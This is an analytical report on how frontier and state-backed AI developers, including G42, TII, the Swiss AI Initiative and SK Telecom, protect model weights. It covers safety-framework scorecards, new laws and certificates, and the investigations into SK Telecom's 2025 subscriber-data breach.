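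Both frameworks also make their requirements conditional on a model's abilities. A model with few dangerous abilities stays at G42's level 1, where ordinary security is enough. Many state-backed developers train models well behind the best, so they could copy G42's framework word for word without having to change how they store their weights.

### G42's ties to the state

The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs G42's board (Associated Press in Fortune, 2024). He is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, and Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) describes him as overseeing sovereign wealth and AI investments. According to Silver Lake, an American investment firm that bought into G42, the other directors included the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department and the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

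Mubadala owns part of G42. Hit 96.7, a Dubai radio station, reports in *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42* that the fund gave G42 two technology companies in the deal but did not disclose the size of its stake. G42 also has private owners. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* calls Microsoft a minority shareholder and lists its president, Brad Smith, as a director.

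Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the state owns most of G42, but the government clearly has enough leverage to make it state-backed under Lu and colleagues' broad definition. Because G42's chairman is the national security adviser, the company may find it easy to get help from the country's security agencies, but it would also find it hard to refuse if the government wanted a copy of a model. G42's four levels address theft, so they don't cover that case.

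### SaferAI's scores

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) drew up SaferAI's scorecard of the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The scorecard was published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each framework gets between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and a firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

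Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI got 33 percent, G42 came third with 24 percent and Google DeepMind got 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues expected low scores because AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built up over decades.

Two groups of criteria concern weight security. One covers security thresholds, meaning how well protected a model must be once it reaches a given ability. G42 scored highest, with 90 percent for the four levels described above. Google DeepMind and Meta got 75 percent, and OpenAI came last with 10 percent because it did not state what would count as sufficient protection. The order changes on the criterion that thresholds be measurable, where Google DeepMind got 50 percent because it refers to RAND and all but one of the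 other companies got zero.

The other group covers the security measures themselves. Amazon scored highest, at 74 percent, followed by Microsoft at 49 and Anthropic and OpenAI at 40 each. Meta got 10 percent, and Naver and Elon Musk's xAI got 0. Amazon's framework describes its security over nearly three pages, names its encryption standards and mentions mathematical proofs that some protections work as designed. Anthropic had described the measures for its lower security standard in detail, but only the intended results for the next standard up.

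### Why the order is not an order of protection

The scores reflect what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. They point out that a company with strong internal practices could score lower than a weaker one with clearer documents, and that companies may not keep their promises. Without independent audits, they write, "external parties cannot distinguish between these cases".

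Scoring companies on what they publish is a particular problem for weight security, because RAND advises developers to keep the details of their protections secret. A company that follows this advice closely will score lower than one that publishes its encryption standards. Those standards also reveal little about the least protected route to a model's weights.

The December ratings, a rough check on these scores, put OpenAI and Anthropic in the same narrow range, although OpenAI had scored only 10 percent on security thresholds. The score correctly reflects how little OpenAI had written about them, but someone who took it for a measure of protection would have expected OpenAI to be far behind.

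A score of zero can also mislead, because it may reflect missing detail rather than weak security. According to METR, xAI says in its framework that its security is good enough to keep determined attackers without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. If true, that would put xAI at about SL3, level with the leading labs. The framework scored 0 percent on measures because it gave no details of how xAI does this. There is separate reason to doubt the claim, since in spring 2025 a leaked xAI key to private models kept working for about two months after a warning.

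Companies with weaker models may also find it easier to make promises. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta got the best score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the strongest developers could learn from the others, or that the others face less pressure to carry out what they write. The second explanation fits G42's level 2 well, because a company that doesn't expect to train a dangerous model soon can promise to keep out foreign states without spending anything yet.

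SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses. This could have raised G42's score even if the researchers did not favour the company, because a framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally contain the things SaferAI looks for. The researchers published their reasoning for each score, so others can check it, but nobody without ties to G42 appears to have rescored the framework.

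Small differences between companies' scores are not reliable either. The study gives G42's governance score as 38 percent in one place and 42 percent in another, and its score for internal audits as both 10 and 25 percent. Companies also keep changing their frameworks. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3, which came out in February 2026. Google DeepMind has since published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and OpenAI has added a second framework to the one SaferAI scored.

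### G42's record since February 2025

G42 (2025) promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a transparency report when it published its framework. It released its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) in October 2025 and intended to update it every year. The second edition was due around October 2026 but does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The transparency report is mostly about ethics and internal committees, with much less on security. G42 writes that 92 percent of its full-time employees had completed basic training on AI risks, and that it uses more than forty questions to check the AI products it buys. It lists a "Cybersecurity Risk Framework" among its policies but doesn't describe it or state which security level any of its models needed or had reached.

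The external reviews are harder to check. In October 2025, eight months after promising them, G42 wrote that it "will conduct annual external governance audits", which suggests that it had not yet held one. It named no auditor and gave no results. G42 may have held a review since then without publishing the findings, which it had not promised to do. SaferAI gave G42's framework 90 percent for external audits, the highest score of any company, based on a commitment that outsiders still can't confirm G42 has kept.

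G42 has published a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that made the same promise in Seoul but had not published one, including Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which trains the Falcon models. Missing such a deadline is a modest sign that a developer puts little effort into public safety commitments. It is a weaker sign of poor weight security, especially for a developer that publishes most of its weights.

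### The Future of Life Institute's index

The July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek). Anthropic came first with a C+. Mistral came last with an F, scoring 0.33 out of 4.3.

The index leaves out G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, HUMAIN, AI Singapore, the Swiss consortium and the three finalists in South Korea's model project. Of the companies it covers, Mistral is the closest to the state-backed developers in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia outside China. Mistral did not return the institute's survey, and the institute recommended that the company publish a full safety framework. Mistral's F therefore reflects missing documents and weak results on safety tests, and gives almost no information about how the company stores the weights of its commercial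 models.

None of the 37 indicators is named for weight security. The closest cover bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and the monitoring of models inside the company. Weight security might also count under "risk treatment", one of four indicators for safety frameworks. These four have the same headings as SaferAI's four groups of criteria, so the two scorecards may share evidence as well as a method. A company's high rankings on both may therefore not be independent evidence.

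Scorecards that measure different things can disagree sharply. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, whereas the site AI Lab Watch gave them 5 and 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit commitments, but a buyer or a ministry still has to decide which score is more relevant to security.

### Laws that require frameworks and audits

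Voluntary frameworks are becoming legal duties for the largest developers.

| Law | What it requires | In force | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | January 2026 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework | January 2027 | Similar, but universities and probably public bodies are exempt |
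| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity; under the code, a framework for the European Commission's AI Office | August 2025 | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; includes public bodies |

California's law requires a framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or unauthorised changes, by insiders as well as outsiders. Companies may redact details that would endanger their security, so a published framework can comply with the law and still omit what an outsider would need to estimate a security level. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

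The revenue rule excludes the Swiss consortium and most public institutes, which earn far less than $500 million a year. It may cover a small company that belongs to a large group, because the law combines the revenue of companies under common control. If a state fund owned both an AI company and an oil company, the oil company's revenue could in principle put the AI company above the threshold.

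For a large company like SK Telecom, the size of the model matters more. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, if A.X K2 used all 688 billion of its parameters for each token, training it on about 24 trillion tokens would cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. If it used only a twentieth of them, it would take nearly 500 trillion tokens, far more than developers usually report. Whether a law applies can depend on technical details that the developer may not have published.

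The EU rules cover more public bodies because the AI Act applies to any provider and has a lower threshold. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but not those released for general use. Developers that sign the code of practice commit to adequately protecting their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model's life. They must also set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including at least outside criminals and insiders. This is more than OpenAI offered in the framework that SaferAI scored.

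The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exception makes sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But the best open models are only months behind the strongest commercial ones, so most state-backed developers would fall under the exception even if they trained a model large enough for the code to cover. The AI Act's general duty of adequate cybersecurity would still apply to a model that poses systemic risk.

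The public may see less than the regulator does, because the EU code requires developers to send their frameworks to the AI Office but doesn't require them to publish more than a summary. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and to serve as its public summary under the code. Outsiders can still expect at most a voluntary framework from developers that these laws don't cover.

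Illinois's audits could be the most informative of these duties, depending on what the auditors check. The version of Anthropic's voluntary policy that SaferAI scored limited outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with the same instructions could confirm that a company had followed its security plan even if the plan was weak. Auditing whether the weights are safe from a named class of attacker would require much more access, of the kind that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

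### Whether written promises can be checked later

Supporters of frameworks can accept all this and still argue that a written commitment is worth having, because people can compare it with what the company does afterwards. Readers can also compare versions to see where a company has weakened its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of three internal councils that its earlier framework had made responsible for oversight. Anthropic published its reasons for dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally, so readers can judge them.

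These examples are about changes in the documents, which anyone can see. A broken security promise is much harder to notice, since it may come to light only after a theft or a leak. If a company breaks such a promise and outsiders have a 5 percent chance each year of finding out, the chance that they know after three years is about 14 percent. If an independent auditor checked every year and had a 60 percent chance of noticing each time, the chance of detection within three years would be about 94 percent. The argument for written commitments is therefore strong when someone with access checks them, and quite weak otherwise.

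The wording of a promise also affects whether anyone can check it. An auditor could easily check a promise that no more than 20 people can copy the weights. G42's promise that theft would be "highly unlikely" is almost impossible to check, because one theft wouldn't disprove it and several years without a known theft wouldn't confirm it. Legal penalties could make promises vaguer, because if California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to replace numbers with phrases like "appropriate measures". The code of practice reduces this problem by requiring a security goal, but an official has to reject goals that are too vague.

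Whether a developer has published a framework is slight evidence of whether anyone there has thought about weight theft. A framework that contains numbers or names particular attackers also gives a future inspector specific claims to test.

### What would settle the matter

Inspectors with inside access could test SaferAI's scores on security thresholds and measures directly by rating the twelve companies against RAND's list and comparing the results. With only twelve companies, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.73 or higher. They could therefore find out whether the scores are a good guide to protection, but would probably miss a weaker relationship. Adding companies that never published a framework would help, and would also show whether companies that publish one tend to have better security.

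SaferAI could address doubts about G42's score by having people with no ties to the company rescore all twelve frameworks with the names removed. The scorers might still recognise some of the texts, but if G42 again came first on security thresholds, its lead would seem to reflect a real difference between the documents.

G42 could answer most questions about its record by publishing a single page with the external reviewer's name, the date and scope of the review, the security level its most capable model requires, and whether the reviewer agreed that G42 had reached that level. The Future of Life Institute could add an indicator for weight security and invite G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute to answer its survey. That would give outsiders the first weight-security scores covering both commercial and state-owned developers.

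## Three state-backed developers read through their public record

SK Telecom has a much fuller public record than the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi or the Swiss AI Initiative, the university programme behind Apertus. This is mainly because hackers stole its subscribers' data and two government bodies then investigated it. The three also have different legal forms, which affects what records exist. All of them publish the weights of their main models, so the remaining security questions are what they still keep secret and whether an intruder could alter a model.

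### The Technology Innovation Institute

TII, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's research council, has published its Falcon models since 2023. When it signed an international safety pledge in May 2024, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said it was committed to making its models open-source, according to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). The only things it still keeps secret are the models it is training now, versions from before safety training, and much of its code and data. For example, it released about 600 billion of the 5 trillion tokens in RefinedWeb, the web text it collected for the early Falcon models.

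Newer Falcon models are smaller, which makes an unreleased one easier to steal. A limit on data transfer that protects a very large model well can be too loose for a small one. Falcon 180B, from 2023, takes up about 90 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The largest Falcon-H1 model, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters and takes up about 17 gigabytes. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying the Falcon-H1 model would take almost five years, compared with 98 years for A.X K2. Copying a tenth of the Falcon-H1 model would take less than six months.

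TII does not appear to advertise an ISO 27001 certificate or any other certificate that covers model training. It trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, so at least some unreleased weights were on a foreign company's machines in 2023. Amazon has many certificates for its data centres, but they don't cover what TII's engineers did with the weights.

Outside scrutiny is just as scarce. Abu Dhabi has an audit body that oversees government entities, but it does not appear to have published anything on TII's security. The UAE's federal data protection law exempts government bodies. No break-in at TII has been publicly reported, but TII would probably have no duty to announce one, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence that none happened.

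TII has more security expertise than most AI developers, because it runs research centres for cryptography and secure systems, and Aaraj led the cryptography centre before becoming chief executive. But its job adverts for cryptographers are weak evidence that it protects its models well, since few of the people hired to study ciphers will work on securing its servers. An advert for someone to control access to the training cluster would be better evidence, but TII has no well-known advert of that kind.

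The safety framework is the clearest gap. TII's name is on the Seoul commitments of May 2024, reproduced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. According to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies had to publish their thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In March 2026, 13 months after the deadline, SaferAI still counted TII among the companies without a framework, and TII does not appear to have published one since.

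A framework would be harder for TII to write than for a developer that keeps its weights private and sells access to its models. TII can't protect a model's weights once they are public, so its main safeguard is withholding the model. The framework would have to state which abilities would lead TII to do that, and that could conflict with its promise of openness. This may explain the delay, though the delay is equally consistent with TII having lost interest.

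### The Swiss AI Initiative and CSCS

The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers also published their training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate checkpoints. Apertus was still in use in 2026, when researchers ran it while testing models for Dutch government use. The initiative keeps fewer secrets than TII or SK Telecom. Its secrets include any successor in training, versions adapted with partners' data, and the passwords and keys that would let someone change the published files.

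CSCS, the national supercomputing centre where the initiative trained Apertus, does not appear to hold an ISO 27001 certificate, though other public centres do. IT4Innovations, the Czech national centre, has had one since December 2018. Its page *Information security* says the certificate's scope includes providing national supercomputing services and processing large data sets. Finland's centre, CSC, updated and expanded its certificates after three outside audits in spring 2025. CSC says ISO 27001 certification is rare among supercomputing centres worldwide, which is probably true, though CSC has an interest in saying so.

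If the certificate is rare, not having one is weak evidence of poor protection. Suppose 20 percent of well-protected centres and 10 percent of poorly protected ones have it. Finding that CSCS has none would lower a 50 percent estimate that it is well protected only to about 47 percent.

The Swiss Federal Audit Office can examine ETH Zurich, which operates CSCS, and publishes many of its reports, but it does not appear to have published one on how the universities store models. Since April 2025, universities have had to report serious cyberattacks to the federal cybersecurity office within 24 hours. These incident reports are confidential, so they help the government more than outsiders.

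CSCS's public record shows one major incident, the May 2020 attack on European computing centres, after which CSCS cut off outside access. Its job adverts for a security analyst and an access-control architect, and its manual, which requires short-lived login keys, are better evidence of its current practice. The initiative has published no safety framework. It did not sign the Seoul commitments, which call for one, and Apertus is probably too small to fall under the laws that require one.

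### SK Telecom's AI programme

SK Telecom came first in the national model project's second evaluation, with 70.6 points out of 100 (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*). Upstage got 69.9 and LG AI Research 69.0. A third evaluation was due in the second half of 2026, and Lee reports that the science ministry had not decided whether to continue the project afterwards. The points came from benchmarks, expert reviews and users' opinions, with no separate category for security, so winning the competition is not evidence of good weight protection.

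SK Telecom has published A.X K2 on Hugging Face (Telecompaper, *SKT releases 688 Bn-parameter AI model for industrial and consumer use*). Its secrets are mostly newer or more specialised than this model. In an interview (안, 2026, *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"*), the company's head of model development, Kim Tae-yoon, described plans for a successor with around a trillion parameters. The company is testing factory agents that learn from records of past defects. It has also given the defence ministry three compressed versions of an earlier model, A.X K1, and wants to supply A.X K2.

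Kim said that clients with sensitive data would run the models on their own closed systems. This keeps a ministry's files away from SK Telecom, but if the ministry trained its copy on military documents, the security of the resulting weights would depend on the ministry.

According to the same interview, A.X K2 uses only 33 billion of its 688 billion parameters for each token, about a twentieth, so it almost certainly falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's and New York's laws. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold for its safety duties. SK Telecom also did not sign the Seoul commitments and has not published a safety framework that sets out how it will protect weights.

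In July 2026 SK Telecom obtained a security certificate that is unusually relevant to model training. It came from the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), which the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) runs to check clouds for use by public bodies. According to SK Telecom's *SKT ‘해인’ 클러스터 CSAP 인증 취득* (2026), KISA certified Haein, a cluster of more than 1,000 advanced Nvidia processors, as infrastructure that customers can rent. Haein met requirements for separating networks and isolating data while the national model project was using it for training.

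OpenAI's and Anthropic's certificates cover products they sell, so SK Telecom has more relevant evidence than either on this one proxy. But like any certificate for rented infrastructure, SK Telecom's certificate doesn't show how many of the company's own model developers can copy a checkpoint, or where else they keep copies. CSAP also has several grades, and SK Telecom didn't specify in its announcement which one Haein received.

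### The theft of subscriber data

Attackers first got into SK Telecom's network on 6 August 2021. They had been inside for 1,351 days when they copied 9.82 gigabytes of data about its mobile subscribers on 18 April 2025. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time attackers spent inside was 11 days.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) summarises the science ministry's final findings, published on 4 July. Investigators checked all 42,605 of SKT's servers six times and found 33 types of malware on 28 of them. Twenty-seven of the types were variants of BPFDoor, which gives an attacker a hidden way back in and avoids normal network monitoring. The stolen data included phone numbers, the numbers that identify SIM cards, and the cards' secret keys. With a key, a criminal could in principle make a working copy of someone's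 SIM, but the ministry found no evidence that anyone had.

The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, traced the attackers' path through the network and found a series of basic failures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025). The company ran its internet-facing, management and core systems as one network, so the attackers could reach its management servers from outside. Those servers held files of unencrypted user names and passwords. From there the attackers could reach the Home Subscriber Server, the database the phone network uses to recognise customers, which returned personal data without requiring a password.

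The attackers installed their malware through an operating system flaw for which a patch had been available since October 2016. SK Telecom installed the vulnerable version a month later and did not patch it until April 2025. It also stored about 26 million SIM keys unencrypted, although its competitors KT and LG Uplus had encrypted theirs since 2014 and 2011, respectively.

On 23 February 2022 a server restarted abnormally, and SK Telecom missed its best chance to stop the theft. Staff dealt with the restart internally, checked only one of six logs and did not report it. The ministry thinks the other five logs could have shown that malware had reached the subscriber database. The regulator goes further and holds that the company confirmed that month that hackers had got into the database server. On either account, the company had more than three years to find the hackers before they took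 the data.

Nobody has publicly established who the attackers were. Security firms have linked BPFDoor to Chinese state-backed hackers, but its source code has been publicly available since 2022, so others could have used it. Even if an intelligence agency was responsible, a competent criminal could probably have beaten the same defences.

In August 2025 the regulator fined SK Telecom 134.791 billion won (about $97 million), the largest fine it had ever issued. That is roughly 5,800 won, or $4, for each of the 23.2 million people affected. The regulator added 9.6 million won for notifying customers late. The ministry made the company let customers leave without a cancellation fee. SK Telecom later sued to overturn the main fine, according to a news report that the US trade representative's office (USTR) reproduced as an exhibit. Winning would not necessarily change the findings about how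 the attackers got in.

### Which certificates SK Telecom held

SK Telecom had several security certificates while the attackers were inside its systems, but none of them was for the subscriber database. In 2023 it announced ISO 27001 and two related certificates for cloud security, which covered the operation of its public cloud and related services (The Asia Business Daily, *SKT Obtains 3 International Information Security Standard Certifications*). In April 2024 it became the first South Korean telecoms company with ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI (The Asia Business Daily, *SKT Obtains International Standard 'AI Management System' Certification*).

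It also had two South Korean certificates, ISMS for security management and ISMS-P, which adds the protection of personal data. MLex's (2025) summary of the penalties includes an order to obtain ISMS-P for the affected telecoms networks, which held the most sensitive records. The order implies that the company's existing ISMS-P certificate did not cover those networks. CyberInsider reports that the chief privacy officer's authority was similarly limited, covering customer services such as the T World website but not the telecoms infrastructure.

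ISMS is a harder case for defenders of certificates. South Korean law requires telecoms operators above a certain size to have ISMS or ISMS-P, according to a contribution to the International Telecommunication Union, ITU (2026). If SK Telecom's ISMS certificate covered the mobile network, auditors passed a company with unencrypted passwords and a flaw it had left open for years. Certification is supposed to be good at catching that sort of neglect. If the certificate didn't cover the network, the failure was letting the company set such a narrow scope. The exact wording of the scope would show which happened.

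Bizhankook names three other South Korean companies that were breached while holding ISMS-P: the bookseller Yes24, the credit card company Lotte Card, and KT. Lotte Card had obtained its certificate two days before the attack. With SK Telecom, that makes four certified victims, but this doesn't show that certificates are useless. If 95 percent of large South Korean companies held one, there would be an 81 percent chance that four companies picked at random were all certified, so four certified victims could be likely even if certificates reduced the risk of a breach.

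In December 2025 the government nevertheless announced plans to apply stricter certification criteria to telecoms companies and to check the most important controls before the main audit, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim. Certificates issued under the new rules could be better evidence than those SK Telecom held in 2025. Haein's CSAP certificate belongs to a separate scheme, so these changes don't automatically strengthen it.

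### What compelled disclosure brought out

Without official investigators, the public would probably not know about the first entry in 2021, the restart in 2022, the unencrypted passwords or the old software flaw. The timeline in SK Telecom's *SKT 정보보호백서 2025*, a security white paper from July 2026, starts in April 2025, with the company recognising and voluntarily reporting the incident. This is accurate but leaves out the incident that the company did not report in 2022. The 2025 report was also late. According to The Asia Business Daily, the company told KISA nearly two days after detecting the attack, although the law allowed 24 hours.

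SK Telecom took much longer to inform its customers. It told them on 9 May that their data might have leaked and confirmed the leak on 28 July, 100 days after it had detected the transfer. In August 2026 the regulator announced a further fine of 3.6 million won for late reporting of a separate leak. According to PIPC (2026), a contractor had left the administrator page of a website for SK Telecom's virtual-world service open to search engines for about six weeks starting in November 2022, exposing data on 1,140 people. The public learned of the reporting failure more than three years after that leak.

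The company had kept no logs for about two and a half years of the intrusion, so the ministry could not establish whether the attackers had taken 290,000 device numbers from another system during that time. An AI developer that keeps its logs for only a few months would leave the same gap, and might then honestly report that it had found no evidence of theft.

Compulsory investigation works less well when a company resists. In July 2026 the regulator, PIPC, accused KT of obstructing its investigation and LG Uplus of tampering with evidence. PIPC had found malware, including BPFDoor, on 38 KT servers. Like SK Telecom's, KT's ISMS-P certificate had a narrow scope, covering only some of its IT services.

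A theft of model weights would fall under different rules. The privacy regulator acted because the attackers took personal data, and weights would seldom count as that. But the duty to report security incidents to KISA applies whatever the attackers took. Since October 2026 the government has also been able to open an investigation on suspicion alone, according to the law firm Hwawoo. On paper, the South Korean government could learn much more about an intrusion at SK Telecom's AI cluster than California's state government would about a theft at OpenAI that hurt nobody. The South Korean government would still decide whether to tell the public.

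### What SK Telecom changed

The regulator's chairman said that the chief privacy officer's limited role had contributed to the breach (The Asia Business Daily, *Personal Information Commission Holds Plenary Session on the 27th*). In its white paper, SK Telecom writes that it has appointed a separate privacy chief, who reports to the board. The security chief, Lee Jong-hyun, also reports to the board and runs a centre that reports directly to the chief executive. The company has a team that attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. It plans to spend about 700 billion won on security from 2025 to 2029 (Yun, 2026, *SKT, KTCorporation Publishes First-Ever 'Information Security White Paper' Since Its Founding*), or about 140 billion won a year, which is slightly more than the one-off fine.

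The white paper lists 257 improvements, and SK Telecom had completed 171 of them by June 2026. Some correspond directly to the investigators' findings. The company had finished all four tasks on encrypting SIM keys, 14 of 16 on accounts and permissions, and 15 of 18 on dividing up its network. It chose the tasks and counted them itself, so the totals do not show whether an attacker would now find it much harder to get in. The chapters on governance and technical defences do not mention model weights. They deal with AI mostly as a tool for detecting attacks and as a way for staff to leak information.

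SK Telecom's recruitment is consistent with the plan but adds little evidence. Korea University Business School's *2025 SK Telecom Junior Talent 채용 공고* (2025) lists graduate jobs in five areas, including AI and security. Applications for the AI and security jobs stayed open until 22 October, 12 days longer than for the rest, perhaps because the company wanted more of these recruits or had more trouble finding them.

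The breach is weaker evidence about Haein than about the phone network. SK Telecom opened the cluster in August 2025, after the ministry had finished searching the servers, and a reorganised security department now protects it. But the same company ran both, and habits such as keeping passwords in plain text tend to spread between departments. A new cluster can also inherit accounts and administrators from older systems.

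### The three records together

| Evidence | TII | Swiss AI Initiative and CSCS | SK Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays secret | Models in training, early versions, most training data | Models in training, adapted versions | Planned trillion-parameter model, client versions and data |
| Certificates and scope | None apparent | None apparent at CSCS | CSAP for the Haein training cluster; ISO 27001 for public cloud; ISMS-P, in 2025 apparently without the phone network |
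| Outside examination | None published | None published on model storage | Two official investigations, both of phone systems |
| Disclosed incidents | None; probably no duty to publish | May 2020 attack on several centres | Theft of subscriber data in 2025; a small leak from 2022–23 |
| Security leadership and hiring | Chief executive with a background in cryptography; no clear evidence on staff who protect models | CSCS has a security officer and has advertised two relevant posts | Security chief and separate privacy chief, who both report to the board; in-house attack team |
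| Technical documents | Papers on models, little on internal systems | Public manual with login rules and fast file transfer | White paper on company-wide security, with no mention of weights in its technical chapters |
| Safety framework | Promised in 2024, apparently unpublished | None, and none promised | None, and none promised |

TII's column is nearly empty, which could mean that the institute is very secure or that it is careless. SK Telecom's column looks worst on incidents because investigators had the power to search its servers. Neither LG AI Research nor Upstage, its competitors in the national project, has had a comparable investigation. The findings about LG Uplus, a phone company in the same group as LG AI Research, are poor evidence about the AI laboratory.

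### Whether each meets a minimum standard

SL2 is a reasonable minimum for the weights these developers still keep secret. It requires strong encryption of every copy and bans copies on laptops.

The public record supports neither the claim about TII nor its opposite. A one-page outside audit showing whether TII encrypts its unreleased models and where it keeps them would be enough to change that.

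Public evidence partly supports the claim that the Swiss consortium protects its models. CSCS's login rules would stop many attackers who rely on stolen passwords, and the centre treats access control as specialist work. But the models might also be on researchers' laptops at two universities, which CSCS's rules don't cover. The public record doesn't show where the consortium keeps copies of its checkpoints before publishing them.

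SK Telecom's case depends on which minimum applies. KISA certified that Haein meets the government's standard for public clouds. The phone network clearly fell short of SL2 until April 2025, and the record does not show whether the AI systems meet SL2 now.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 2 percent of companies at SL2 or above and 20 percent of those at SL1 would have had a breach like SK Telecom's. The breach would then lower a 50 percent estimate that the phone network was at SL2 or above in 2025 to about 9 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance that the AI systems share the phone network's weaknesses, and the breach is otherwise irrelevant to them, the estimate for the AI systems is about 30 percent. If 90 percent of developers at SL2 or above and 40 percent of those at SL1 hold a certificate like Haein's, the certificate raises that estimate to about 48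 percent. After a record fine, two investigations and a new certificate, an outsider's estimate would be almost back to 50 percent. Published results from an independent attack test on Haein since the reforms would change the estimate much more than any of these.

### Whether one ranks above another

The record does not support ranking any of the three above or below another. SK Telecom's breach is not enough to put it last, because a ranking based on incidents would mostly reflect how much outsiders have been able to find out. TII has no known breach, but nobody has published a search of its servers. CSCS had an incident in 2020, but the attackers were after computing time, and its login rules have changed since.

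A fair ranking needs comparable information about every company. In the South Korean investigation, the regulator could state that SK Telecom protected its SIM keys worse than KT and LG Uplus because it knew how all three stored them. But a sound ranking on one control doesn't extend to a whole company. KT had encrypted its keys for years, and attackers had still put the same kind of malware on its servers.

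Haein and CSCS are the most alike of the three developers, since both are large clusters that serve outside users. Haein has a certificate that CSCS lacks, and CSCS publishes rules from which outsiders can work out how users log in and move files. To judge which protects its models better, an outsider would need to know how many people can copy an unreleased checkpoint from each cluster and how fast it can leave. If 15 people could copy it from one and 300 from the other, an outsider could rank the two on access, whatever their certificates. Comparing TII with either would require the same two facts.

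Since the three publish most of their models, protection against tampering may be a better basis for comparison than protection against theft. A developer can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the checksum and see whether it matches. If the developer publishes the checksum on a separate website and signs it with a well-protected key, an intruder who breached only Hugging Face could not replace the model unnoticed. Outsiders would not need permission to check whether each of the three does this. A matching checksum would not reveal whether an intruder had altered the model before the developer calculated the checksum.

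### Whether any ranks above or below the commercial labs

Late in 2026, reviewers placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so ranking a state-backed developer above them would require evidence of hardware limits on outgoing data and a very large security team. None of the three public records contains anything close to this evidence. SK Telecom's budget could pay for such a team, but its white paper describes that money as spending to protect customers and networks.

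There is a better case for ranking the three developers below the labs, but the public record does not establish it for any of them. For the Swiss consortium, the case depends on where it kept its unreleased checkpoints. If they were in CSCS's ordinary user environment, which allows fast transfers, they were less well protected than SL3 requires, but that conclusion does not hold if they were in a restricted area with its own limits.

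The judgment on SK Telecom depends mainly on whether its AI systems were separate from the network the attackers controlled. The attackers were inside for more than three years and could have copied far more than the 9.82 gigabytes of subscriber data they took. Even RAND's example limit would have let them take that data in about two years and ten months, though it would have protected the compressed weights of A.X K2, which are 35 times larger. But SK Telecom failed to find the intruders for years and had no limit that stopped them from copying the data in April 2025. If an investigator found that model checkpoints had been reachable from the infected servers, that would justify ranking the company's weight security at that time below the labs' current level. The Haein certificate makes the same finding less likely today, because KISA checked that the cluster's networks were separate.

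A single fact would hardly be enough to judge TII's security strong or weak. The two reviewers' reports that place OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's scale relied on people who had studied the companies for years, and TII has no similar group of former employees, advisers and critics who speak publicly about its security. A rating would have to come from an inspector invited by TII or the Abu Dhabi government and allowed to publish at least the level and the systems covered.
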